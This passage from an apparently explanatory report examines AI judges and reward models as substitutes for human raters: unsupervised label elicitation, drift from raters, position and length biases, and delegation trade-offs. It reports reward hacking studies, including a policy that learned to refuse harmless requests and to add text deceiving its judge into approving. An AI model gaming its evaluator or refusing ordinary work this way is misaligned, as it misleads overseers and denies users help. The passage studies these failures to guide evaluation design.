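Li and Cai also describe two situations that no amount of unlabelled data can tell apart. A student that learns from a certain teacher has an error 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A developer needs some correct labels to find out which situation it is in. The proofs cover only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a whole language model, but they show that good data on agreement is not enough in general to tell whether a student will outdo its teacher.

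More labels from the same teacher can make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study simple linear models in which the student is no more capable than the teacher. The student can still outperform the teacher, but often only with a moderate number of labels. With too few it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that a student should not train too long on weak labels.

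A student may also beat its teacher on the data it trained on but lose on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones, then tested them on other collections of preferences about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. They also developed a fix that keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before this training. The fix helped overall, but one student that used it beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the collection it had trained on and by 4.69 on a second, then fell 2.61 behind on a third. The three collections differ in their prompts, style and labelling rules, so part of what a judge learns from one group of raters may not apply to another.

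### Labels without raters

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that works without outside supervision. A language model labels a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. The model has had its initial training on text but none on human feedback. Jiaxin Wen also led the experiment in which feedback training made wrong answers harder for raters to spot.

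ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (inconsistency)

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the results. Inconsistency is the number of contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

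The paper illustrates this with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, along with the reverse of each. The probabilities below are invented.

| Claims marked true | Probability of each label, given the others | α × predictability | Inconsistency | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 90% | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
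| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 40% | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four | 95% | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labels easily beat the mixed ones, because a model shown honesty marked as harmless will predict the same for correct code. But marking everything true scores best, because a uniform label is easy to predict and the penalty, which counts each contradictory pair twice, is small. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

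Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search builds up a good set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and picks the one with the best score.
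4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

At the start, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5, but after 1,000 steps the chance is only about 2%. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search recover from a bad start. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt as examples.

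The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 models to compare ICM's labels with human or correct labels on four tasks. The table shows the accuracy of models trained or prompted with each kind of label.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
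| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | One crowdworker per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, the researchers estimated from 100 pairs that people are right only 60% of the time.

### What counted as right

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the "right" answer was the majority choice of four human raters. ICM's 2.5-point advantage therefore means its labels produced a better predictor of a small panel's choices than single crowdworkers' labels did. A panel of four cancels out some random error, and ICM seems to have avoided some of it too. The result doesn't show that ICM corrected any of the panel's mistakes.

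The test would usually have penalised a judge for making such a correction. If 60% of raters prefer the dangerous warfarin answer, four raters drawn at random will favour it 48% of the time, split evenly 35% of the time, and favour the correct warning only 18% of the time.

The blog posts are better evidence that a model can outdo people, because guesses can be checked against the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves. But guessing a blogger's sex from word choice is a statistical task, at which language models have an obvious advantage. Success at it is weak evidence that a judge could weigh medical advice better than a rater.

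In the most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good.

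The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, which rated the assistants about equally. That result is useful to a company that already trusts this reward model. But no user or specialist rated the answers in this comparison, and a reward model from the same company might share preferences or blind spots with the models it was scoring. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), which summarises an earlier version of the work, reported a stronger result, in which an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its counterpart trained using human labels.

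### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that one as the winner. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

Nothing in the poems or the instruction connects quality with the sun, so the most coherent set of labels will reflect some more common idea of a good poem. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the missing information is about one person. Likewise, a model may have learned that some people prefer 40-word answers to 400-word ones, but it can't determine whether a particular rater does unless someone tells it or shows it the rater's choices. For private tastes like this, the rater's labels are the only source, and there is no other standard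 by which a judge that ignores them could be right.

A short description of users' taste can be enough for a model to predict their preferences. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) gave the model a description of a type of user, such as one who likes direct, concise answers, and used ICM to infer which answers that type would choose. A model prompted with these inferred choices predicted the users' preferences correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one prompted with the users' real choices.

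They did the same for the most common survey answers in 13 countries and scored 71.7%, against 71.2% with real labels. ICM alone did badly for some countries, including Nigeria. When the researchers added four real answers from Nigerians, on the questions where the model was least certain, accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. With four answers to randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42%. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too little about such groups. This could explain the result for Nigeria, but probably not for Britain, which was also among the three countries with the worst results, because English-language text must contain plenty of British opinions.

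These are group averages, so they don't show that ICM could predict an individual Nigerian's views or the preferences of a user who fits none of the descriptions. The researchers leave individual users to future work.

### Moral judgements

A judge might be able to improve on its raters on moral questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM with four open models on everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM labelled at least 81% of the claims correctly with every model. On a second benchmark, training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on human labels for most tasks.

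ICM's accuracy depended on the kind of question. With the smallest Llama model, it got 86% on common-sense morality but only 60% on utilitarian questions, which asked which of two experiences was more pleasant. With the largest model, it got 82% on the utilitarian questions.

The correct answers again came from people. The first benchmark collects crowdworkers' judgements and is presented as a record of what they think, not as a moral standard. For much of the second, several annotators had to agree before a question was included, which excluded many hard cases. A model can score well on both by knowing conventional opinion. A model with a better moral view than the crowd's would be marked wrong where the two differed.

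Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirmed human rights equally for 213 social identities. ICM failed on 4.1% of statements, compared with about 10% for ordinary chat models. However, the desired answer to every statement was yes, so some of the improvement may come from ICM's tendency to give everything the same label. ICM's consistency check is meant to prevent this, but it would not have done so here because the statements don't contradict one another.

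A set of moral labels can be coherent without being about right and wrong. A commenter on the authors' forum post, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, described running the method on everyday dilemmas and asking the model to explain its labels. According to the model's explanation, the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty, and both sides of that division include things people consider good. This was one informal trial, and a model's explanation of its own labels may be inaccurate.

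### When another pattern fits better

Some of ICM's success may have little to do with its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who also co-wrote the original paper, tried much simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On the helpfulness task, a model shown a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of a model shown several correctly labelled examples. On that task and the maths task, training the model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked nearly as well as training it on correct labels.

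They also found problems in the original tests, including a stray space at the end of the prompts that probably made the untrained model look worse than it was. In their own setup, the model got about 75% on the blog posts without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. So the model seems to outdo people on this task, but mostly without ICM's help.

The test of misconceptions leaked some of its answers because its consistency rule grouped responses that were all true or all false. If one response in a group was obviously false, the method could label the others false without any other evidence about them.

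Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop. With over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing. They did not test ICM at that size.

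There are also theoretical reasons to expect limits. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the model's initial expectations already approximate the real data well. This fits the idea that the methods bring out knowledge the model already has, and the result does not guarantee success where the model's expectations are wrong.

The more serious danger is that the model can distinguish true statements from false ones, but its labels follow some other pattern that stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several related methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When the task was to label whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched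 the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they often assigned about as much confidence to their verdicts on the opinions, which have no correct answer, as to those on the maths. A judge built this way might not abstain when raters disagree about values.

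Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models and deliberately difficult data, so their results don't show how often a current model would fail. But developers most want such methods for questions that people can't answer, where they would have no correct labels to reveal a failure. On drug safety, for instance, a model might know both what pharmacists have established and what most people assume. Labels that followed the popular assumption could be as consistent with each other as labels that followed the pharmacology, and ICM's score would not distinguish them.

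## How a judge drifts from its raters

A judge that disagrees with its raters may be fixing their mistakes or making its own. A *correction* is a departure from the raters' verdict that they would endorse if they knew and understood more, such as preferring the warfarin warning. *Drift* is a departure they would not endorse even then.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about medicines, with one correct answer in each pair, and get 700 right. Two AI judges then label the same pairs, and each agrees with the raters on 800.

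| | Rater errors it reverses | Correct ratings it reverses | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | – | – | 700 |
| Judge 1 | 160 | 40 | 700 + 160 − 40 = 820 |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 140 | 700 + 60 − 140 = 620 |

Both judges agree with the raters 80% of the time, and if the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second, both have a kappa of about 0.6. Yet Judge 1 is much better than the raters and Judge 2 is much worse. If the raters are right 70% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time could be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time.

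To tell these judges apart, someone who knows more than the raters has to look at the disagreements. A pharmacist who checked 20 disagreements for each judge would side with Judge 1 about 16 times and with Judge 2 about 6 times. Checking disagreements still wouldn't reveal the mistakes each judge shares with its raters, 140 for Judge 1 and 240 for Judge 2.

Agreement rates can also hide which way a judge errs. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two rubrics that one judge used to decide whether an AI agent had completed customer-service tasks. The judge's agreement with the real outcomes, which software had recorded, did not differ significantly between the rubrics, but the judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with the first rubric and 11.5% with the second. The gap comes from only three attempts,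 so it is weak evidence that the second rubric is better.

### When no answer is correct

Nobody can fill in the table's last column for questions of taste or values, but the definition of drift still applies because it depends on what raters would endorse. No new information would change the taste of the rater who likes short answers, so a judge that picks the long answer for that rater has drifted.

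When a group disagrees, the developer has to compare how often the judge and the group choose each option, instead of comparing single verdicts. If 65% of people would print the slur in a song lyric and 35% would mask it, a judge that chooses printing 95% of the time nearly always sides with the majority. But it widens the gap between the two options' scores from 0.62 to 2.9 in log-odds, and a policy trained on its labels would almost never mask the word.

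Some raters have no preference between two responses, such as two ways of saying hello, so the judge can't contradict them on that pair. But if it always picks the longer greeting, it will help train a wordier chatbot, and those raters may well care how wordy a chatbot is.

### The judge's own opinions

When a developer's instructions don't cover a case, a judge falls back on its own defaults. This may be why the votes in Fulay and colleagues' experiment moved towards those defaults.

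A judge can drift from its raters even when the instructions are clear. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the scoring criteria for 1,000 health conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama models, leaving everything else unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the Llama ones. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. The judge may also have misread them, rather than consistently favoring certain medical answers.

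A second AI judge is less help in detecting this than it seems, because models tend to share opinions. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other, but the judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common. A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

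If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of the errors on those items, a judge saw a contradiction between two texts where there was none. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous.

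These calculations treat the reference labels as correct. If ten judges all knew about a drug interaction that the raters had missed, they would also agree with each other more than with the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern of agreement across companies and two kinds of judge. It lists possible causes, including shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions, and disagreement among the raters, and concludes that its data cannot separate them.

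### Position, length and style

Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites a study by Shi and colleagues of twelve judges and over 100,000 verdicts, which found that each model has its own stable position bias, strongest when the answers are close in quality. If the developer shuffles the order, this bias mostly acts like random error, but it does more damage when the order follows a pattern. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an early version of their benchmark partly because the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

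Randomizing the order of answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for length or style, because those are features of the answers themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had three people compare each pair. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models did so more than half the time. They also picked answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked those too, so this preference was largely an accurate record of human preferences.

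The researchers traced some of these preferences to the human choices that the reward models learned from. In 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. People may have chosen it for other reasons, but jargon is easy for a reward model to detect. Even a reward model that learned this preference exactly would score jargon 0.18 higher. Under the formula for the best policy with τ = 0.1, a policy that started out using jargon half the time would then use it 85% of the time. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the conflict with human majorities somewhat, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

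### A taste for AI-written text

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and an AI judge rated 100 stories by human writers and 100 by language models without being told which were which. People gave the AI stories significantly higher marks for authenticity and elaboration, but their marks did not differ significantly on the other nine qualities. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

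On creativity, the judge and people favoured the AI stories by similar average margins, 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for people. The judge's margin was statistically significant because nearly all its marks were close to 5. The gap on novelty was 0.70 for the judge but 0.15 for people, and on surprise their gaps ran in opposite directions. The judge's marks for creativity followed its marks for elaboration most closely, whereas people linked creativity more to novelty, originality and surprise.

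Whether a judge's preference for AI writing counts as drift depends on which raters it replaces. In one test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human prose. The 516 general readers tended to favour AI text for writing quality, choosing it in 50–62% of trials depending on the model. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to find AI-edited scientific text clearer and more exciting. A judge that favours AI prose may therefore be recording general readers' preferences correctly, but it would be drifting if it replaced trained writers.

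Rewarding phrasing is harder to justify in a judge meant to assess substance than in one meant to record preferences. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers' average score for human-written research papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an AI had polished 40% of the text, changing the phrasing but not the content.

Judges also tend to prefer their own answers, which is a fault only when those answers aren't better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this bias by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with a separate estimate of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead uses questions with known answers. It found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge was bad at the task, and having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced it.

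A judge that can't answer a question may accept a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's. With this control, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

### The wording of the instructions

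Two developers can ask a judge for the same thing in different words and get different labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this with 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges sometimes give different labels even when the wording stays the same, so the researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted that inconsistency.

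Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they checked facts. Agreement fell by only 4.5 points when they chose the better of two chatbot answers, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the researchers were confident of a loss above 2 points only for coherence and fact-checking. Rewording therefore affects judges that score single answers during training more than judges that compare answers, which are fairly robust to it. Some of the rating changes were probably small, but coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced the scale to two values.

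*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a more worrying figure for comparisons, where changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The test covered only ten questions and two judges, and the two prompts were not quite equivalent because one also asked for step-by-step work.

A developer usually picks one wording for the judge's prompt and uses it for every label, so any bias from that wording acts like a mistake that all the raters share.

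A small change in a model's instructions can change the values it applies. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* tested how well a model could imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, in voting on 35 shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model matched ISS on over 90% of them, but agreement shifted noticeably depending on whether the instructions stressed "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". The model was right to respond to the difference in meaning, but a developer could easily pick one phrase without noticing that the choice mattered.

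The wording of the answers can matter too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that switch their preference when an answer is reworded, even though the meaning stays the same and people's ranking would not change. A policy in training can exploit this.

### A policy that learns to exploit its judge

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, happens when a policy learns answers that score well only because its judge is wrong about them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model as a stand-in for the true standard, trained other reward models on its labels, and trained policies against those. As training went on, the policies' scores from those other models kept rising, but their scores from the standard eventually fell.

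In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design to test judges that reason before giving a verdict. Their reference, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning, then practised matching its scores.

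The researchers trained three small chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference to score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. Models trained with non-reasoning judges mostly reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the reference rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse, but neither it nor a KL penalty prevented it.

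Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly full marks from their own judge, but their scores from the reference kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal.

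The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, the policy trained from Llama 3.1 with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower there. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference's instructions several times to include warnings about the trick, but the reference still failed to detect it.

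None of this had been apparent from the judges' agreement with the reference. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on 738 test answers.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Collapsed |
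| 4B, reasoning, taught the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement is an average over the test answers, which came from other models, not from the policies in training. An exploit can be too rare among those answers to affect the average. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is useless but gets a 9 from the judge, while ordinary answers get a 6. A test of 738 answers would probably include at most one such answer. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.3, the optimal policy would give the useless answer 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues generally used no penalty, so their policies were even freer to move towards such answers. A policy could learn in the same way to exploit a judge that gives way when someone insists, as most of Wu's judges did.

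The reference was itself an AI, so high scores from it don't show that a policy improved. Its scores fell when it detected something the training judge had missed, but they could rise either because the answers were better or because both judges had the same weakness, and the only way to tell was to read the answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference's reasoning makes a judge more effective. The judge may also have learned the reference's errors, which would explain why an exploit found against one worked on the other.

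Nobody collected human ratings for this experiment, so it can't show how closely gpt-oss-120b agreed with people to begin with. The deceptive answers openly refused ordinary requests, so they probably would not have fooled many raters. But a policy trained on people's approval could find tricks that do fool people.

### Judges that learn from judges

Developers also use models to write and label the training data for later models, some of which become judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that most of the judges it tested favoured student models trained on answers the judge had written, and that the bias was stronger when the student was smaller. Such a judge tends to reward its own habits in its students, and a student that later becomes a judge may pass them on.

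The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated rounds of training can amplify a model's biases. Political bias grew over successive rounds in one experiment, and models' preference for their own outputs grew when they trained on their own verdicts.

A judge's preference can grow or fade over successive rounds. Suppose a judge prefers jargon 55% of the time, and each round widens the Bradley-Terry score gap behind that preference by half. After five rounds, the judge picks jargon 82% of the time. If each round instead shrinks the gap by a fifth, the rate falls towards 50%. Fresh human labels could help to shrink the gap if the people supplying them don't share the judge's taste. The title of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests a more reassuring outcome, in which rounds after the first change little.

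Checking each judge against its predecessor would not reveal a slow change. If every new judge agrees with the previous one on 95% of comparisons, the fifth new judge could agree with the original on as few as 75%. Judges from the same line are also poor checks on each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of 0.36–0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

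### Raters and cases that change

A judge that stays the same can still drift from its raters, because they may change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had more than 400 people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Some pairs came up repeatedly, and people changed their answers to these 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

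The researchers then fitted small neural networks to each person's choices. For people whose answers and overall pattern of choices both changed a lot, the networks' predictions were wrong about 16 percentage points more often than for the most stable people. Predictions for the less stable group also generally got worse as the number of questions since the training data grew.

When a rater's choices change over time, it isn't obvious which ones a judge should follow. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a judge fitted to their earlier choices represents their views better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make that judge out of date. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which happened.

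The model's output could also change the raters. Cheng and colleagues' participants felt more in the right about a dispute after a sycophantic response. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that ratings collected during use capture immediate approval, and people may judge the same advice differently once they have acted on it.

Suppose a judge favours 400-word answers, the chatbot becomes wordy, and users come to expect this. New raters will then pick long answers more often, and the judge's agreement with them will rise even though the judge hasn't changed. Agreement measures only how closely the judge and raters match, so it can't show which of them changed. Keswani and colleagues did not study changes caused by AI, so their figures don't measure how common this is.

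A judge can also drift from its raters when the cases it scores change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned judges' instructions to match human ratings of online-shopping chats, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad chats. In one set of tests, a judge with a tuned scoring rubric had 58% less error than an untuned judge before the change but 12% more just after it. With further tuning, its error was 25% below the untuned judge's by the end. All twelve combinations of judge and tuning method lost some of their advantage at the change, and most never fully regained it. The study used a single benchmark, and it gave the judges accurate human scores immediately, which developers can rarely do in practice.

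### Human labels drift too

Much of this would also happen with human raters. The votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark favoured the longer answer about 70% of the time, although some of those answers may also have been better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, among the ordinary problems of human data, and recommends regular audits.

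Hiring human raters does not prevent a policy from exploiting its judge either, because the reward model fitted to their labels has its own weaknesses. Developers can collect new human labels on the policy's latest answers, but they can do this whichever kind of judge they use.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares the conditions under which human feedback and AI feedback might fail. Both have trouble when judging an answer is no easier than writing one, or when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Dung and Mai think human feedback is more limited by what people can understand, while AI feedback adds the risk of collusion between the model and its judge. Their analysis is theoretical. The deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment was not collusion, because the judge gained nothing from it.

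A fair assessment therefore compares the judge's errors with the raters' own. In the opening example, Judge 1 drifts on 40 pairs, but a developer who rejected it for that would go back to raters who are wrong on 300. The raters would still be the safer choice if their 300 mistakes were scattered and the judge's 40 all rewarded the same trick, because a policy trained with the judge could learn that trick and use it everywhere.

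## Which judgements to hand over, and how raters can check them

People often hand decisions to someone who doesn't entirely share their aims. An investor would rather not pay an adviser's fees, and a patient would like the doctor to spend longer on the case, but both may still do better than if they decided alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when delegating to an AI is better than deciding alone, given the AI's accuracy, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it.

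In the simplest version of their model, every decision is whether to accept a gamble. Accepting a bad one and turning down a good one are both errors, and each costs the amount at stake. A chooser's expected loss, L, is the average cost of its errors over the decisions likely to come up. Delegating makes sense when

L(AI) ≤ L(self)

An AI whose values differ from the delegator's will make some choices that the delegator counts as errors. These count toward the same total as factual errors, so greater factual accuracy can make up for them.

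Suppose a developer needs verdicts on 1,000 pairs of answers. In 100 of the pairs, one answer is dangerous, and a mistake has a weight of 10. In the other 900, the answers differ only in style, and a mistake has a weight of 1. The developer can use raters, who know little medicine, or an AI judge that has medical knowledge but is biased towards long answers.

| Pairs | Raters' error rate | Judge's error rate | Raters' loss | Judge's loss |
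|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on safety | 40% | 10% | 400 | 100 |
| 900 on style | 5% | 30% | 45 | 270 |
| All 1,000 | | | 445 | 370 |

The developer should use the judge, even though it gets style wrong six times as often as the raters. If instead there were only 50 safety pairs and 950 style pairs, the raters' loss would be about 248 and the judge's 335, so the developer should keep the raters.

Trusting an AI with every possible decision takes much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the delegator would have to agree with the AI's preferences once she knew what it believed and wanted. Otherwise there would be some decision she would rather make herself. The judge in the table fails this test because it favours long answers, but it can still be the right choice for this batch of work.

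Reach complicates the comparison, because an AI may face different decisions from the ones its delegator would have faced. This happens when an AI judge is used in training, where the policy learns to write answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge's error rate on safety rose from 10% to 50% as a result, its loss would be 770, and the developer would have been better off with the raters. The full condition for such cases compares each chooser's losses minus its gains, calculated on the decisions that chooser would face.

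The theory assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of neural networks. It also takes the error rates as given, but a real developer has to measure them.

### Splitting an answer into its qualities

If the judge handles safety and the raters handle style, the loss falls to 100 + 45 = 145, which is lower than the total for either column of the table. Coyne recommends this kind of division, with separate labels for separate qualities and a different role for raters in each. He notes that even "helpfulness" can be split into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and he cites work in which labels for each aspect outperformed a single overall label.

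Factual accuracy goes to a deciding judge, which can draw on more knowledge than the raters have. Taste goes to a recording judge, because the only standard is what the reader likes. Contested limits, such as whether a chatbot should take a side in a political dispute, go to a representative group. Coyne himself would leave style mostly to the developer, because he thinks it has something like a property right in how its chatbot talks. Raters may know more about what customers like, though.

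This works well on the original warfarin pair. The deciding judge rules out the cheerful reassurance, and how friendly it sounds no longer matters.

It works less well when the qualities are hard to separate. Suppose two answers both correctly warn against combining the drugs. One does so in 25 words. The other takes 200 and also explains the signs of internal bleeding and when to get urgent help. The user likes short answers. Everything in the short answer is true, but it leaves out something that could matter, so its length is partly a question of taste and partly one of accuracy. People also disagree about whether a chatbot should give emergency instructions at all.

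The deciding judge might give the short answer 0.7 for accuracy and the long one 1. The recording judge might predict that the user would give the short answer 1 for style and the long one 0.2. Neither judge can determine how much accuracy should count relative to style. The short answer wins by 1.7 to 1.2 if the two count equally, but the long one wins if accuracy counts more than about 2.7 times as much as style.

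A developer could avoid weighting accuracy against taste by putting accuracy first and letting taste break ties, but the result would depend on which omissions count as inaccurate. If every omission counts, the longest answer will nearly always win and the user's taste will rarely matter. If only false statements count, a user who prefers short answers will get the short one, however dangerous its omission is. A pharmacist can estimate how often the omission would hurt someone, but not how much risk a shorter answer is worth.

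Coyne acknowledges that his proposal doesn't resolve conflicts between qualities, but he replies that a single overall label also contains a weighting that nobody openly chose. That is a good reason to split the labels anyway, since a developer can at least see and dispute a weight of 2.7.

### Dividing the work between people and an AI

Raters and judges can also share the work within a single quality. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. The researchers used this to give each sentence to whichever was likelier to be right, an arrangement called hybridisation:

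1. The AI checks a sentence 50 times, and its most common verdict becomes its answer.
2. The share of runs that gave this verdict becomes its confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise, several people check the sentence and the majority decides.

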